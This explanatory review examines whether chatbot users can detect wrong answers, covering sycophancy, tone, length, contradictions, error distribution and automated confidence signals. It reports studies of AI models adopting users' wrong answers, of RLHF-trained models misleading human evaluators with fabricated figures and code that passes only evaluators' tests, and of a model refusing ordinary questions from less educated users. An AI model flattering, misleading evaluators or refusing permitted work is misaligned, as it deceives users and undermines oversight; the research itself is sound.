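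The preference for more agreeable responses was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 14.2 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, and by 7.8 points when experts or the evidence were divided on the claim. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena is closest to ordinary use, because its voters judge responses to their own claims. Their choices suggest that people prefer responses that agree with them even when they are wrong, at least on moral or personal matters, but annotators in other settings may not.

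### When is it reasonable to trust your own belief?

Comparing an answer with what one already believes can be rational, because prior belief is evidence. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, and a user, independently of the model, is right 35% of the time. If their answers match, the model's answer has a 79% chance of being right. If they differ, it has a 66% chance and the user's own answer only a 15% chance. The user then has good reason to check the model's answer, but little reason to replace it with their own.

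How much a disagreement should lower a user's confidence in an answer depends on how often that user is right. If the model is right 95% of the time, disagreement from the same user lowers the chance that its answer is right only to 94%. Disagreement from a specialist who is right 90% of the time lowers it to 66%. Comparing an accurate model's answers with their own can therefore help specialists a great deal but lay users only a little.

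People can use their beliefs in this way only if they know how reliable those beliefs are. In the preliminary test by Jones and colleagues, the students were 64% confident on average but right 47% of the time. The researchers had looked for questions that people would find difficult, so the students may be less overconfident on ordinary ones. Someone who trusts a belief too much will reject correct answers that contradict it and accept wrong answers that support it, even if they otherwise reason well. An AI's answer can also become a belief that people then try to confirm. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

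Agreement also loses its value as evidence if the model has adapted its answer to what the user believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, a 2026 paper, describes a user who tells a chatbot what they think and asks for more evidence. If the chatbot selects examples that fit the user's idea, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample, each example makes the user more confident but gives them no new information about the world. The user doesn't need to be biased or want to be right for this to happen.

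Even a small amount of sycophancy can make an answer that matches the user's less likely to be right than one that differs. Suppose that the model with 70% accuracy adopts the user's answer on 30% of the questions. An answer that matches the user's then has a 53% chance of being right, while one that differs has a 66% chance.

Real models do adapt to what users tell them. Sharma and colleagues found that when a user suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they were very unsure, the accuracy of the 2023 models fell by up to 27%. The effect was smallest for GPT-4. Users can avoid this by not mentioning the answer they have in mind, but that may not be enough if the chatbot already has information about them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points.

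## Do length, fluency and tone help users or mislead them?

Readers with no firm belief about a question can still judge an answer by its length, fluency, friendliness and internal consistency. Such a cue helps only if it is more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones, or the reverse, and readers respond to the difference. A cue that makes people accept both kinds of answer more often only creates a response bias. Tone and polish mostly seem to have this effect. Contradictions within an answer can be more useful, though readers often accept answers that contain them.

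### Friendly chatbots

Yazan and colleagues tested tone by changing the style of a chatbot's answers while keeping the facts the same. They had GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answer six questions in its usual neutral style. A second version of the chatbot then rewrote the answers with emojis and emotional words, opening each with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants who got the warm style had 1.9 times the odds of agreeing with right answers and 2.1 times the odds of agreeing with wrong ones. Someone who agreed with the neutral chatbot 60% of the time would therefore agree with the warm one about 75% of the time, whether or not it was right.

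The evidence that warmth had any effect is only moderate, since the increase was not statistically significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together. Participants also found the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating it 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

The harm from such a shift depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Half the answers in this experiment were wrong, so the shift adds one false belief for every true one. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, it would add one false belief for every nine true ones.

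In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people each ask a chatbot one health question from a list of samples. The chatbot's answers were always wrong, but participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Some replies were wildly false. One, quoted by McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People trusted the false information more when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational style weakens people's assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement.

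Because this chatbot never gave a right answer, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The style may instead make them more likely to believe any answer, right or wrong, as the warm style seems to have done in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

Liao and Sundar also tested a tool for verifying the reply. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group had to press a verification button before continuing, a third could choose whether to press it, and a fourth had no tool. Nearly half of those given the choice pressed the button. Trust fell only among people who pressed it. People who chose to check may have been more doubtful from the start, which would exaggerate the benefit of the optional button.

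A human-like manner may also soften people's reaction to errors. Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Can you imagine?*, found that people were more satisfied with a service chatbot they perceived as human-like, and that its false statements lowered their satisfaction less. This doesn't show that users failed to notice the errors, since they may have noticed and forgiven them.

Politeness may affect users differently from warmth. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave participants a difficult quiz and report that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its false statements. A chatbot can be polite without being chatty or enthusiastic, so the results on politeness and warmth don't necessarily conflict, but they make it risky to treat all friendly language as a single cue.

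### Is there a best length?

The most encouraging result on length comes from a very small experiment. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, 24 professionals judged GPT-5's answers to 15 items from a test of critical thinking. In one item, a passage calls freedom of speech an important right in modern society, and the question is whether the passage assumes that free speech was not always important to democracy. Each answer was an analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight answers were right. In the other seven, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis intact.

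The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into thirds by length. The table gives their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right answers accepted | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

At face value, medium length helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and they rejected more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones. The bell-curve formula gives AUCs of 0.47 for short answers, 0.76 for medium ones and 0.59 for long ones.

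However, there were only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, an average of two or three per length, so one error that was unusually easy to spot could account for much of the medium answers' advantage. The intervals are wide, and those for wrong answers overlap. The researchers also used whatever lengths GPT-5 produced, so the medium answers may have dealt with easier questions. Steyvers and colleagues, who varied length deliberately, found that longer explanations didn't make users better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but their short and long versions differed so much in length that they could have missed a best length in between.

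The kind of error planted may matter more than the length of the answer. The analysis still supported the original conclusion, so readers could in principle have caught every error by comparing the last line with the text above it. Some did, and one wrote that the breakdown seemed fine until "a switch at the end". Yet participants missed 46% of the errors in medium answers and around 70% or more in the others. A very short analysis may contain too little reasoning to contradict a false conclusion, while a long one gives readers more to keep in mind. The experiment can't test this explanation, but if it is right, the best length depends on the kind of error.

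### Equally convincing explanations

Fluency would help readers if models wrote less convincingly when they were wrong. In August 2024, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people a chance to notice such a difference. For each of twelve difficult two-option questions, they had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write one paragraph explaining why the right option was correct and another explaining why the wrong option was, then lightly edited both for readability. Each participant saw eight answers from a fictional system called Theta, half of them right, and received no feedback. Only some of the answers came with their explanation.

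On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how well each response justified its answer. Among responses without source links, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

The next table shows how often participants chose the same option as Theta, averaged over responses with and without source links. It separates out explanations that contradicted themselves, which occurred only with wrong answers.

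| Response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 70% | 73% |
| Consistent explanation | 79% | 83% |
| Self-contradictory explanation | None occurred | 70% |

Consistent explanations raised agreement with Theta's right answers by about 9 percentage points and with its wrong answers by 10, so they made people more willing to accept an answer but no better at judging it. Adding source links to a bare answer helped people judge it, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10.

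Kim and colleagues suggest that readers without much time or knowledge rely on superficial qualities such as fluency. They didn't vary fluency, so their experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of having an explanation. In a final questionnaire, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. A missing explanation was a poor reason to doubt an answer, because the researchers had assigned explanations without regard to whether the answer was right.

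In an earlier study described in the same paper, more conversation also raised people's confidence but did little to improve their answers. In June 2024, 16 people used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. They then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or challenging the previous response. They gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three, they moved from a wrong answer to the right one, and in two of those ChatGPT had also given the right answer the second time. Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

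### Answers that contradict themselves

One of those 16 participants did catch an error by noticing a contradiction. The question was whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant spent three more rounds checking individual facts and reached the right answer. People can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, so contradictions could help users who have no other way to judge an answer.

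To see whether it helped more generally, Kim and colleagues looked for contradictions in the explanations they had written for the larger experiment. They found them in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers and in none of the twelve for right answers. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. Another answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third agreed that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, then named echidnas as another exception.

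Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. They rated the contradictory explanations only slightly lower as justification (5.13 against 5.59). Kim and colleagues had expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions, since the texts were short and needed no specialist knowledge. But they didn't ask whether participants had noticed, so some may have seen the contradiction and accepted the answer anyway.

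Readers could have got much more out of this cue. Someone who trusted contradictory answers less and all other explained answers equally would have an AUC of 0.625, because a quarter of the wrong answers would get lower confidence than all the right ones. The actual participants rejected contradictory answers only 14 percentage points more often than consistent wrong ones. Averaged over all the wrong answers, that raises the rejection rate by about 3 percentage points, which adds less than 0.02 to the AUC if only accept-or-reject verdicts count.

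Even this small gain is uncertain, because the contradictions occurred on three particular questions, and people may have found those wrong answers less believable for other reasons. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, removed this problem by having GPT-4o write both contradictory and consistent explanations for the right and the wrong answer to each question. In August 2025, 604 people each saw eight answers, two of each kind.

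One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, in Jamaica. The right answer is yes. In the contradictory version of the right answer, the explanation stated that diving in the area had been completely banned. In the contradictory version of the wrong answer, the explanation described the city as a popular diving destination, open to tourists all year.

Participants agreed with 85% of consistent answers and 62% of contradictory ones. This 23-point drop is larger than the one in the earlier experiment. It is also much better evidence that contradictions reduce agreement, because Chen and colleagues controlled which answers contained them. The drop may be larger partly because the contradictions were more obvious, since the researchers included them deliberately. They also appeared in half of the answers, which gave participants more chance to learn to look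 for them.

Noticing a contradiction did not help these participants find the right answer, because right and wrong answers contradicted themselves equally often. Someone who rejected Theta's "yes" about Port Royal because of the supposed ban would have chosen the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues did not test whether contradictions reduced agreement with right and wrong answers by different amounts. Their experiment shows that readers respond to contradictions, but whether this helps them depends on how often real models contradict themselves when they are right.

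Contradictions also differ in whether readers can use them to find the right answer. In the Brazil example, the population figures were enough to work it out. In the Port Royal example, readers can tell that one of two statements must be false, but not which one. It would be sensible to look it up, but none of the answers in this experiment had a source link.

Before the questions, most participants had watched a video under five minutes long that presented language models as either machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how the models produce text. People who watched it agreed with 87% of consistent answers and 57% of contradictory ones, a gap of 30 points. They had become more sensitive to contradictions, but none of the videos clearly changed how often people agreed with Theta overall.

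The companion video led people to attribute more thoughts, intentions and other mental capacities to language models, but they did not rely on Theta's answers noticeably more. This counts against the idea that seeing a chatbot as human-like is enough to make people trust its facts. A conversational style may increase trust only when it appears in the reply itself, although health advice from a talkative assistant and short factual answers from Theta also differ in other ways.

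### Wrong answers from newer models

These experiments may overstate how often wrong answers contain contradictions that users could notice. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to defend a wrong answer, and in the Brazil case the model gave figures that refuted it. When a model is wrong because it has the wrong figures, its answer won't contain that kind of contradiction. Kim and colleagues report that the explanations resembled those they got by simply asking the question, but they did not count how often contradictions appeared in GPT-4o's own mistakes. The GPT-5 errors are even less informative on this point because the researchers inserted them all.

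Contradictions also become harder to interpret as models get more accurate. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and contradicts itself in a quarter of its wrong answers but only 2% of its right ones. About 12 wrong answers and 19 right ones would then contain contradictions. A contradiction would still be a good reason to check an answer, because it raises the chance of an error from 5% to about 40%. But rejecting the answer would usually be a mistake, and checking only the contradictory answers would miss three quarters of the errors.

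Yazan and colleagues had trouble collecting wrong answers. They had planned to use questions that earlier models with web search had answered badly, but newer models got most of them right. They kept one question, which was hard because several sources came close to the answer without meeting every condition in the question, and wrote five more that were hard for the same reason. They then sampled GPT-4.1 with web search to get a right and a wrong answer to each question. After they removed a few words and links, the two answers had a similar structure, and both had working links.

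An answer can contain this kind of mistake without contradicting itself. One question asked which global investment firm had recently committed $5 billion to a fund focused on India in 2025. The chatbot's wrong answer was BlackRock, but no firm had done so. Another question asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. An explanation of how many people mosquitoes kill could be accurate, well written and consistent. A reader would have to reread the question and notice the word "single" to find the mistake.

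## Why are the remaining errors found where users cannot check them?

Suppose a chatbot makes ten errors, five on topics its user knows well and five on unfamiliar ones. If the user catches 60% of the errors on familiar topics and 10% of those on unfamiliar topics, the user misses an average of 2 errors on familiar topics and 4.5 on unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar topics then account for 69% of the 6.5 undetected errors, even though the chatbot made the same number of errors on both kinds of topic.

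These figures are invented, but three mechanisms could concentrate real errors where users cannot check them. Models may err more on rare facts and hard problems, which users also know least about. People may ask mainly about things they don't know. Finally, users and developers remove the errors they notice, so the unnoticed ones remain.

The odds that an undetected error is on an unfamiliar topic are the product of three ratios of unfamiliar to familiar topics: the number of questions, the error rate and the share of errors missed. The table applies this to 100 questions, with figures for familiar topics first.

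| Assumption | Questions | Error rate | Undetected errors | Share on unfamiliar topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only detection differs | 50 and 50 | 10% and 10% | 2.0 and 4.5 | 69% |
| The model also errs more on unfamiliar topics | 50 and 50 | 6% and 14% | 1.2 and 6.3 | 84% |
| The user also asks more about unfamiliar topics | 30 and 70 | 6% and 14% | 0.7 and 8.8 | 92% |

A topic should count as familiar only if the user knows something relevant about it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who rated a topic as more familiar were more likely to accept wrong answers about it.

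### Rare facts and hard problems

A language model can calculate a sum it has never seen, but it can't derive a stranger's birthday from other facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays to explain why rare facts lead to errors. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears repeatedly in their training text, whereas a less famous person's birthday may appear only in an obituary.

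The paper derives a minimum error rate for such facts from the share that appear exactly once in the training text. It builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next item in a sample being new is about equal to the share of items that have appeared only once so far. If a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people who appear only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next birthday from the same source is missing from the text, in which case a model asked for it can only guess or decline to answer.

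Tests of recent models mostly find lower accuracy on rare subjects and harder questions. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5 wrote long texts about subjects such as rivers, and its factual accuracy scores were 0.74 to 0.88 on popular subjects but 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that models' accuracy on everyday trivia fell as the questions got harder.

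*Beyond Questions* (2026), however, found that GPT-5.4 was more accurate about obscure subjects than popular ones. The paper divided 600 subjects into three groups by how many statements the database Wikidata holds about them. GPT-5.4's statements were correct 69% of the time for the most obscure group and 62% for the most popular. This may be because a model describing an obscure subject can leave out facts it hasn't learned, while answering a user's question usually requires a particular fact. The effect differed between models.

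When a model gets a rare fact wrong, its probabilities may be little help in finding the right answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident errors by two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B. On common facts, the correct continuation typically ranked fifth or sixth among the candidates for the next piece of text. On rare facts, the correct continuation typically ranked 16th for Qwen and 42nd for Mistral, and it was outside the top 100 for more than a third of Mistral's errors.

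It is less clear whether the remaining errors become concentrated in hard or obscure questions as models improve. The review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models tend to improve more on frequently mentioned facts than on rarely mentioned ones. But *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU exam questions and found that accuracy improved fastest with size on the hardest questions.

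A fact that is rare in training text may still be familiar to the person asking. Someone who asks about their own village can spot mistakes that an outsider would miss. *PhantomBench* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest in fields such as health and law, where rare terms come up often and people turn to models because they lack expertise. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. The best evidence that models and people struggle with the same questions still comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found that models were less accurate on questions that people expected to be harder.

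### What people ask about

Usage data are consistent with people asking mainly about what they don't know, but don't prove it. OpenAI and Harvard researchers analysed about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, made up 28.3% of the chats. Requests for information grew from 14% to 24% in a year, and tutoring made up about 10% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in 2026.

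People who want information or tutoring presumably lack some of the knowledge they would need to check the answer. But someone who wants help writing an email usually knows what it should say, and users who ask for code can test it. In its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that coding made up about a third of conversations with its chatbot Claude in November 2025, while educational tasks, mostly coursework and teaching materials, made up 15%.

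These categories don't show what users already knew. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) counts a message as "asking" if it seeks information or clarification, which covers both a beginner's question and a specialist's request to confirm a detail. The claim that people ask mostly about unfamiliar topics is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one for advice and information.

### Training on what raters notice

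A user who notices an error can discard the answer. Training on human ratings filters out errors in a similar way on a larger scale, because raters mark down the errors they notice and training makes those errors rarer. Training doesn't penalize errors that raters miss, and it may even reward changes that make errors harder to notice.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by measuring how well people judged the output of two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. One model, based on Llama-2-7B, answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its choice. The other, based on Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote Python programs.

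During training, automatic scores replaced human raters. For the story questions, the researchers tried two scoring models, one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, people had checked a program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Passing the two simplest tests correlated more strongly with human verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

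People then judged the outputs without knowing which version had produced them. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who could consult the story and had three minutes per question. Ten engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table below shows their results on 250 questions per task, and its lower two rows give figures from before and after training.

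| | Stories, imitated judgements | Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs accepted | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the last row using only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase can't be due to the models failing different questions.

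The evaluators became more lenient, but they also seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. About half of the story answers were correct, so leniency alone would have let through more wrong answers but also prevented some false rejections. By the bell-curve formula, if the evaluators had only lowered their threshold, about 44% and 43% of their verdicts on the stories would have been wrong. The actual figures were 58.5% and 48.2%. The calculation is rough because the false acceptance rates come from a subset of the questions.

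The evaluators also tried at least as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). Most evaluators did worse after training, including 90% of those who judged programs.

The evaluators' comments indicate how training changed the model's answers. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of made-up economic figures. The model's programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the trained model's program passed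 every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier version's program passed 58.3%, yet often failed the evaluator's first test.

When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

### Faults in the training set-up

In a 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this was ordinary training. They inspected the code and found that the model was given only a short opening extract from each story, less than a tenth of the average story length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these extracts lacked the information needed to answer the question. The scoring models were given none of the story. Because the model could not learn to answer correctly and the scoring models could not check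 its answers, training could reward almost nothing except persuasive writing. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the original code themselves, the model learned to pick the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the training with the full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original. When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the scoring model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It no longer fell as the score rose, however, so the choice of model or the added reasoning also affected the result.

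*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argued that cutting texts short is common in popular training software, and that hiding the story from the scorer simulates human raters who don't have time to read it. The original paper mentioned neither feature, which weakens its claim to have studied a standard procedure.

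The flaw matters less for the question of which errors survive, because it turned the experiment into a test of training when the rater can't check the answer. In those conditions, training improved the arguments but not the answers. With the story available, training made the model more accurate. Together, the two experiments suggest that training on ratings removes errors only where the ratings carry information about whether the answers are correct.

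Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the remaining 28% of wrong answers had become harder to spot. They also re-ran only one of the three settings. The programming task had milder problems. About a third of its task descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect on programs.

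The evidence for this mechanism is uneven. Users clearly discard some of the errors they notice. Training can also make errors harder to notice, at least in small models under poor conditions. But we can only infer that training has shaped the errors of today's commercial chatbots in the same way. OpenAI found serious faults in training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", but this shows only that raters miss such errors.

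### Worse answers for users who can check less

Models may also be less accurate for people with less education or weaker English. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by putting a short autobiography of an imaginary user before each question. One described a neuroscientist from Boston, and another described a man from a Russian village who had little schooling and wrote in broken English. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science exam questions answered correctly when the user's education and country were varied.

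| | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

The effect was large for Claude and absent for GPT-4, though GPT-4 lost two to three points with another set of biographies of less educated users. Llama did much worse with any biography, including the highly educated American's, so education alone can't explain its drop.

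Refusals explain part of Claude's drop, because the study counted them as failures to answer correctly. Across the two question sets, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of those without a biography. It told one such user that a question about ovulation had nothing to do with his interests in fishing and folk music. Such a refusal is unfair and unhelpful, but it doesn't leave the user with an undetected error. The biographies were also caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves this way. Chatbots that store details about their users could still gather similar information.

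Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) later tested more realistic differences in writing. In *Lost in Translation*, they rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of English and gave them to 34 open models. The least fluent requests got substantially lower-quality responses than the most fluent ones. The models mirrored weak vocabulary and organisation but didn't copy spelling mistakes. This is only indirect support, because writing quality is not the same as factual accuracy.

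Results for other languages are mixed. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), leading models answered questions about Nigerian statistics less accurately in Nigerian Pidgin than in English, and less accurately still in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. But *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found no detectable overall difference between Persian and English on engineering questions, perhaps because both versions shared the same formulas and much of the technical vocabulary. Still, the answers to up to a fifth of those questions switched between right and wrong when the language changed.

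If language models give less accurate answers to users who have less knowledge to check them with, those users would miss more errors. None of these studies measured how many errors the affected users caught. But in the statistics experiment by Li, Song and colleagues, non-native English speakers were less likely to report a chatbot's mistakes.

### Random errors and a shrinking total

A user who knows nothing about a topic can still catch some errors by asking again. Hägele and colleagues put the same questions to several 2025 reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, at least 30 times each. They split the errors into *bias*, the tendency to give a particular wrong answer, and *variance*, the tendency to give different answers on different attempts:

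error = bias² + variance.

"Incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose error comes entirely from inconsistency. Incoherence increased as the models reasoned longer about a question.

Asking a question again can expose errors even on topics the user doesn't know. If a model picks a wrong answer on 30% of attempts and otherwise gets the question right, a second attempt will contradict a wrong first answer 70% of the time. The user can notice the disagreement without knowing which answer is correct. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, repetition only makes it look more reliable. Averaging many of o4-mini's answers reduced variance, as theory predicts, but left bias unchanged, so repeated questioning would also not remove the errors that are hardest to notice.

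"Random" here describes the errors across repeated attempts at one question. It doesn't mean that errors are spread evenly across topics, and the models were less accurate on questions that took longer reasoning.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that a very accurate model could have high "incoherence" because its few errors vary, and that larger models often became more consistent. The research team conceded in a reply that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long chains of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options, so the pattern may come from the questions and not the models. Either way, a user would see answers change between attempts, which is what matters for detecting errors.

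Zhou and colleagues found that models also fail on easy questions. Users miss some of those errors too. In the opening example, 31% of the undetected errors are on familiar topics.

Finally, better models make fewer errors overall. Suppose the ten errors fall to four, one on a familiar topic and three on unfamiliar ones. With the same catch rates, undetected errors fall from 6.5 to 3.1, although the share of these on unfamiliar topics rises from 69% to 87%. A user who stopped checking altogether would miss four errors, still fewer than 6.5. But a user who trusted the better model enough to ask it three times as many questions would miss about nine, more than before.

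## Do automated confidence signals flag wrong answers better than people do?

Automated signals flag wrong answers better than people do on most question-and-answer tests. The better signals have AUCs between about 0.7 and 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for lay readers of chatbot answers. They also don't depend on what the user knows, so they can flag errors on topics the user can't check. But they tend to miss mistakes that a model makes every time. Researchers have seldom had people and a signal judge the same answers. In one large study that did, combining the two worked better than either alone.

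### Reading the model's probabilities

For a multiple-choice question, the signal is the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all the answer letters. If A gets 0.40 and B, C and D get 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, the total is 0.80 and the model's confidence in A is 0.40/0.80, or 0.50.

An answer in the model's own words consists of several pieces of text, each with its own probability. Multiplying these probabilities would give long answers lower scores, so researchers average their logarithms instead. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 multiply to 0.36, but averaging their logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.71 per piece.

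How well this signal flags wrong answers depends on the model's settings. Cacioli raised the *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, from 0.1 to 2.0. This increased the signal's AUC for Mistral-7B on trivia questions from 0.62 to 0.76, even though the model got fewer answers right.

For trivia, Steyvers and colleagues instead used the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked about its own answer. Such figures can be badly inflated. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, models gave a confidence for each of a question's four options, which should add up to 100% because only one option can be right. When the researchers presented the options as the model's own answers, the average total ranged from 198% to 315%, depending on how they asked. Inflated figures can still rank answers usefully, but they are not reliable estimates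 of the chance that an answer is correct.

### Semantic entropy

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this as a confidence signal. They had a model answer the same question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. *Semantic entropy* measures how spread out the answers are across the groups.

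The version described in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) needs only the text of the answers. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

H = −Σ p log p,

summed over all the groups. One of Farquhar and colleagues' examples asks what the drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is a protein variant called KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes named G12D. Suppose that seven of ten answers name G12C and three name G12D. With natural logarithms,

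H = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3) = 0.61.

Ten matching answers would give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30. A system could warn the user whenever the entropy exceeds some threshold.

Each question gets a single score, so a user who received the answer G12C and one who received G12D would get the same warning. Grouping mistakes also affect the score. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and sometimes gave only the year and sometimes the full date. The program put these answers in separate groups, which made a correct answer look uncertain.

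Farquhar and colleagues tested open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.70, and measuring the spread of answers without grouping them by meaning gave 0.69.

The extra answers cost money and take time. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts eleven model calls for semantic entropy with ten samples, two for the true-or-false question, and one when the model states its confidence along with its answer.

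### Stated confidence and reasoning models

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "very likely". Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared stated confidence with option probabilities in four models that answered without reasoning first, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4. AUCs were 0.62 to 0.80 for option probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. On one set of exam questions, Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

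Kumaran argues that stated confidence mostly reflects how likely a model is to commit to its answer. In a second step, each model chose between giving its answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUC 0.16 higher on average.

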